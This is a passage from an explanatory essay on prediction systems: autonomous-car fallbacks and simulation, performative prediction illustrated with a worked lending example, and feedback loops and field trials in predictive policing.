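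Slowing down also reduces how much the car has to predict. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but about 7 metres from 30. At the lower speed, it can get much closer to a pedestrian before it has to predict whether they will step out. Slowing down is a fallback, an action that is reasonably safe whatever people do. It works for Landgrebe and Smith's child running after a ball even if the training data contain no flock of birds, as long as the car detects something in its path in time.

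Engineers can also use simulation to fill in rare events missing from the record. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear only about 271 times in Waymo's driving history, but a simulator can stage it 100,000 times with different speeds and positions. The simulated cases need to cover the different ways the event can happen, but they don't have to occur in realistic proportions. If the car crashes in 0.1% of the simulated cases, and the real event happens once in a million miles, the event will cause about one crash in a billion miles.

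The simulated people still have to behave like real ones in the ways that matter. If every simulated pedestrian stops on hearing a horn, the test doesn't show how the system handles a deaf pedestrian. Someone must also either think of an event and stage it, or build a simulator that produces it without anyone specifying it.

Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show a limit of these methods. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops and extends its stop sign. In the first months of the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing such buses. Some happened after the company had changed its software to prevent them, and it issued a formal recall in December 2025. The situation was familiar and easy to describe, and the buses behaved as usual, so human behaviour was not the difficulty. The crash comparison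 would not have revealed the problem either, because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone.

The other failure occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But as a fallback, a car would sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and cars stood still in the road and blocked traffic until the company suspended the service.

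The fallback handled a single dark traffic light, which was a familiar event, but the planners had apparently not allowed for thousands at the same time. Test cases drawn one at a time, from the road or a simulator, will miss this kind of failure even if each case is realistic, because the failure depends on how many occur together.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Instacart also began to label products as "low stock" or "many in stock". It reports that far fewer customers then ordered items that were unlikely to be available. This is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the behaviour it is about. The record changes too. Nobody looks for an item that no customer has ordered, so the company receives fewer reports on the items it expects to be missing. Kenneth Gergen's point that people react to published theories also applies to this forecast, which customers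 see while they shop.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues described mathematically how a model's predictions can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. They replaced the usual distribution of new cases, D, which does not depend on the model, with D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. Each time a company retrains, it fits the model to behaviour that the previous model helped to produce. They studied whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model.

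Suppose a lender charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and that higher interest makes more borrowers default. If the lender forecasts that 8% will default, 8% do. Otherwise the default rate is

8% + s × (forecast − 8%),

where s measures how strongly borrowers respond. The lender starts with a forecast of 10% and uses each year's default rate as the next year's forecast.

| Year | Forecast when s = 0.5 | Forecast when s = 1.5 |
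|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 18.1% |

With the weaker response, the gap between the forecast and 8% halves every year, so the forecast settles at 8%. With the stronger one, the gap grows by half every year. A forecast of exactly 8% would still be correct in that case, but after even the slightest error, retraining moves the forecast further away. Data on more borrowers would not help, because the lender in the table already measures each year's default rate perfectly.

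People can also react against a forecast, as drivers do when they avoid a road that an app marks as busy. Then s is negative, and the forecasts alternate between too high and too low. The swings die out if s is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produces leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if

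ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the distribution of cases can move when the model changes by a given amount. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty for errors curves around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how much the penalty's slope can change when the model or the data change. For a lender who forecasts an average and penalises squared errors, γ/β is 1, so the dividing line is the same as in the table.

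A stable forecast is accurate but may still do harm. With s = 0.5, a lender that forecasts an 8% default rate will see 8% of its borrowers default and have no reason to doubt the model. If the lender set interest rates as though nobody would default, only 4% would. The prediction therefore causes half of the defaults it correctly forecasts. Testing the model against recorded outcomes cannot reveal this, because the record contains no borrowers who were offered the lower rates.

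The guarantee for exponential weights has the same limitation, because it does not cover the outcomes that a different forecast would have produced.

These mathematical results do not show how large s is for real borrowers. To measure s, a lender would have to vary interest rates among similar borrowers, ideally at random, and compare default rates.

### Police patrols and the crimes they record

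Police forces have used forecasts of crime to decide where to patrol. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives this as an example of a computer learning rules from past observations instead of taking them from an existing policy. Officers find more crime where they look for it, so if the forecast sends them back to the same places, the record will reflect past patrols as well as crime.

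Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Their model resembles an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The police draw a ball to choose where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. The districts with the most recorded crime therefore get the most patrols.

Suppose that police assign patrols to districts A and B in proportion to recorded crime, and that the record starts with ten crimes in each. A patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. Each recorded crime increases a district's share of later patrols, so A's share tends to grow. Ignoring chance, the record will show 1,000 crimes in A and 100 in B after about 5,850 patrols. A will then get 91% of patrols, although it has only twice as much crime as B and might reasonably get two-thirds.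 In the long run, its share approaches 100%.

Suppose a system divides patrols between two districts in proportion to their recorded crimes, and new crimes are recorded only by patrols. If the districts have the same crime rate but A starts with 20 recorded crimes and B with 10, A can expect two-thirds of the patrols and therefore, on average, two-thirds of the newly recorded crimes. The new records do not correct the unequal start, and the forecasts will look accurate throughout because the records they are checked against depend on where the patrols were sent.

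Ensign and colleagues found that reweighting can correct the feedback loop. The more often police patrol a district, the larger the share of the crimes they find there that the forecast ignores. If A gets 80 of 100 patrols and B gets 20, the system ignores 80% of the crimes police find in A and 20% of those they find in B. If the patrols find 16 crimes in A and two in B, the system keeps 3.2 and 1.6, a ratio of two to one, which matches the ratio of crimes found per patrol. Reweighting works only while both districts still get some patrols. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, but in the model they do not remove it.

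These results come from a model and show what would happen if police followed the forecasts and recorded crime as the model assumes. *To predict and serve?* (2016), a well-known earlier study, was also a simulation, and no police force had patrolled according to its forecasts. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a commercial forecasting algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland. They calculated that it would have directed police towards black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

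Field trials have found less bias, but they tested a narrower question. In Los Angeles, officers received a map each day from either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues compared the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. There were more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but no more than expected given their higher crime rates. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm.

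In the trial, the algorithm did not make the pattern of arrests noticeably worse than analysts did, but both relied on records of past crime, so the result does not show that either was fair. The trial also could not detect a feedback loop that builds up over years, because the same officers worked from both kinds of map and the results of both went into one record. The forecasts covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report. The loop should be stronger for drug offences, which police mostly discover for themselves.

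Patrols can also prevent crime, which lowers the number of crimes recorded. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (2021), Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned police districts to different ways of using a forecast. Where a marked car patrolled the predicted squares, property crime was 31% lower than expected, though the squares were so small and had so few crimes that this could have been chance. Unmarked cars had no clear effect. If the reduction is real, a successful patrol will make a correct forecast look wrong, and a model retrained on the resulting records may direct patrols away from squares where they are preventing crime.

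Some forecasts were of little use even without either effect. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the same company's software had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. A police captain said that the department had seldom used the predictions, so patrols are unlikely to have prevented the other predicted crimes. Officers who followed every prediction would have come across the expected crime less than once in 230 visits. This rate alone does not show that the software chose its areas badly, because most forecasts for one small area during one shift will be wrong even if crime there is several times more common than average.
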